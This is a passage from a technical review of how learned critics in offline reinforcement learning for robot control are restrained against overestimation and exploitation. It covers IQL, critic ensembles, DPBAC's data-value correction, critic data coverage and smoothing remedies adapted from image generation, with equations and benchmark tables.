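Realism rose in all eight comparisons. The most relevant case is the larger generator trained on HPS, where ordinary training had lowered realism but training with the extra reward increased it. Its aesthetic rating fell from 0.65 to 0.58, probably because the colours became less exaggerated, but remained above the untuned model's 0.55.

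The judge and the detector are different models, so the gain is not just a higher score on the training reward. But the detector ranked the flawed image higher in 39 of the 202 pairs, and longer training could favour the artefacts it misses. The generator is not a diffusion model, but the method needs only finished images, so it should work with one.

### Critics that learn only from recorded actions

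Implicit Q-learning (IQL) keeps overestimates of unseen actions out of the critic's training by never evaluating an unrecorded action. Zhou and colleagues use it for their main critics, with two losses:

L_V = E[ |τ − 1(Q(s,a) < V(s))| · (Q(s,a) − V(s))² ]

L_Q = E[ (r + γV(s′) − Q(s,a))² ]

Here s′ is the next state, γ is the discount factor, and 1(…) equals 1 when its condition is true and 0 otherwise. At τ = 0.5, V(s) is the average value of the recorded actions. Zhou and colleagues set τ to 0.9, so an action better than V counts nine times as much as a worse one, and V moves toward the value of the better actions. For example, V converges to 0.9 if half the recorded actions in a state have value 1 and the rest have value 0, and to 0.5 if only one in ten has value 1.

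The same asymmetry also favours overestimates. If all the actions are equally good, but the estimates are 1 too high for half of them and 1 too low for the rest, V settles 0.8 too high, even though the critic is evaluated only on recorded actions. Taking the lower of two critics' estimates, as Zhou and colleagues do, reduces this bias.

IQL also doesn't stop a policy from exploiting the trained critic. The critic still gives a value for any action, and nothing in its training corrects the values of unseen actions. The noisy-action gradient used an IQL critic, and it reached higher critic values than best-of-N but had lower success than QGF.

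Avoiding unseen actions during training may also make a critic less useful. Zhou and colleagues replaced the IQL critic in QGF with one trained on actions sampled from a QAM policy, and QGF performed much better across 20 tasks. The new critic averaged the estimates of ten networks, while the old one took the lower of two, so the larger ensemble may account for part of the improvement.

### Ensembles that take a low estimate

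An ensemble is a group of critics that start from different random weights. Their estimates tend to differ more where data are scarce, so an algorithm can subtract a penalty for disagreement or use the lowest estimate.

Conservative value estimates have worked best when the critic and the policy train together. They weaken the loop in which the policy and the critic reinforce each other's errors. DAC's critic values grew without limit when the penalty was too small, and OGPO's conservative advantages largely removed the drop in success at the start of online training.

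A critic ensemble does not guarantee protection against reward exploitation, as MolmoAct2 shows. Kim and colleagues scored action chunks by the mean of ten critics minus half their standard deviation, but success collapsed when they picked the best of four chunks. The policy was frozen, so there was no feedback loop between policy and critic for a remedy to weaken.

The penalty also affects the ranking only if the critics disagree more about some chunks than others, because subtracting the same amount from all four leaves their order unchanged. A chunk overrated by 0.1 falls behind an equally good rival only if the critics' standard deviation for it is more than 0.2 higher. All four chunks came from the policy that had collected the critics' training data, so there is no obvious reason for the overrated one to differ much more from that data than the others do.

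The ten critics may also have shared an error, which would make the penalty small. Measuring how much the critics disagreed about the chunks that MolmoAct2 executed would help show whether they shared an error or the penalty was too weak.

A more cautious value estimate isn't always better. In their goal-reaching experiments, Zhou and colleagues used the lower of two critics' estimates for the cube tasks but the average for the puzzles.

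### Pulling the critic toward the value of the data

Dong, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Diffusion Policy with Behavioral Advantage Correction for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use a second critic as a reference. This critic estimates Q_data, the value of an action if the robot then continues as in the dataset. Their method, DPBAC, adds a correction to the main critic's usual training target:

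target = r + γ·Q(s′,a′) + η·(Q_data(s,a) − Q(s,a))

The correction lowers Q when it is above the reference and raises it when it is below. Once training settles, Q equals its own target, so on average

Q(s,a) = [r + γ·Q(s′,a′) + η·Q_data(s,a)] / (1 + η)

At η = 0.35, the value used in the experiments, the result is 74% ordinary target and 26% reference value. Errors in later estimates therefore fade faster as they propagate backward. With γ = 0.99, each step multiplies an error by 0.73 instead of 0.99, so an overestimate ten steps ahead keeps about 4.5% of its size instead of 90%. Real improvements over the data shrink in the same way, so too large a correction could limit how much the policy improves.

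The method applies the correction only to recorded actions, so it doesn't directly correct values for unseen ones. Dong and colleagues prove that the training rule converges when γ + η is below 1. At η = 0.35 and γ = 0.99, the sum is 1.34. The formula above still has a solution, but the proof doesn't guarantee that training will reach it.

Dong and colleagues compared the critic's estimates with the returns the policy earned, which few of the other studies do. On two walker datasets, the error was large without a correction, shrank as η increased, and grew again when η became too large. Performance similarly rose and then fell as η went from 0.15 to 0.95.

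DPBAC was also compared with other ways of restraining a critic. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) lowers the critic's value estimates for actions outside the data, and SCORE uses an ensemble to suppress uncertain estimates.

| Method | Movement, nine datasets | Mazes, six | Kitchen, three | Pen, two |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IQL | 65.2 | 27.2 | 36.9 | 48.2 |
| CQL | 72.0 | 22.2 | 2.5 | 24.5 |
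| SCORE | 81.2 | 47.0 | 1.4 | 0.9 |
| Diffusion Q-learning | 84.4 | 57.1 | 53.9 | 58.2 |
| DPBAC | 87.4 | 62.9 | 59.7 | 62.2 |

SCORE did well on the movement tasks but failed almost completely on the kitchen and pen tasks. The ensemble may not be the cause, because SRPO, a diffusion method in the same comparison, also failed on them.

DPBAC had the highest average in every group, but its lead depends on how well the other methods performed in the comparison. Dong and colleagues reran them all and got 84.4 for Diffusion Q-learning on the movement tasks, below the 88.0 that Wang and colleagues had reported. The 88.0 is slightly above DPBAC's own score, and BDPO's reported score is 94.7. The measured fall in critic error is therefore better evidence for the correction than the comparison of scores.

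### How much data the critic needs

Zhou and colleagues trained the critic on 100%, 50% and 25% of the dataset and used each version to guide the same policy. On some tasks, success fell when the critic had less data. QGF had still performed well when only the policy had less data, so the amount of data seems to matter more for the critic. They explain that a wrong gradient can push the robot away from an action that was already good, so a strong policy doesn't protect against a weak critic.

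This is a mild test of coverage, because even the smallest dataset held 25 million steps. By comparison, Yang and colleagues trained the critics for their physical arm on 40 attempts per task. Korniak and colleagues trained critics on different numbers of object types and found that variety matters too.

Repeating the guidance sweep with all three critics would test the link between coverage and overoptimisation more directly. If a poorer critic is easier to exploit, success should peak at a smaller guidance weight. If the peak is lower but at the same weight, the poorer critic is probably just less informative.

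### Image remedies tried in control

RSA-FT smooths the reward, but researchers working on control have mostly smoothed other quantities. AGF averages the derivative of the policy's sampling steps over four slightly altered chunks and leaves the critic's gradient at the finished chunk unchanged. On LIBERO, with one guidance weight per suite, this raised average success from 70.3% with a single chunk to 71.5%, a difference that could be chance. Zhou and colleagues found that a similar average, used in the version of QGF that includes the derivative, did worse than leaving the derivative out. This kind of smoothing can make guidance steadier, but it can't remove a false peak in the critic.

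The noise-aware critic that Zhou and colleagues tested also has a precedent in image generation, where classifiers trained to resist small adversarial changes give better guidance. But their critic learns to predict the original critic's values from noisy chunks, so it also learns the original's mistakes. It did worse than QGF. Yao and colleagues smoothed the critic's gradient over the length of the chunk and reported large gains, but their initial policy was very poor.

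A closer counterpart to RSA-FT would take the critic's gradient at a slightly worse action, â − ρ∇Q/‖∇Q‖. Best-of-N could score several small variations of each candidate and use the lowest as that candidate's score. Neither version needs a new critic, but both appear to be untested on diffusion policies. MolmoAct2 would be a good test case for the best-of-N version. If success recovered, the critic's errors were probably narrow peaks; otherwise, they were probably too broad for smoothing to remove.

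Control researchers have used hand-written checks for infeasible actions, with mixed results. For example, Patil and colleagues penalised large movements, and Sheng and colleagues penalised paths through obstacles.

A learned detector like ArtifactReward remains a proposal for robots. Engineers could label a few hundred short recordings as feasible or infeasible, train a model on them, and penalise the movements it rejects. This could catch jerky motion or an impossible grasp. It probably wouldn't have prevented the collapse of MolmoAct2, because the policy had generated every executed chunk without guidance and each one may have looked normal. To catch failures that build up over many ordinary-looking chunks, the detector would have to judge longer stretches of the attempt.
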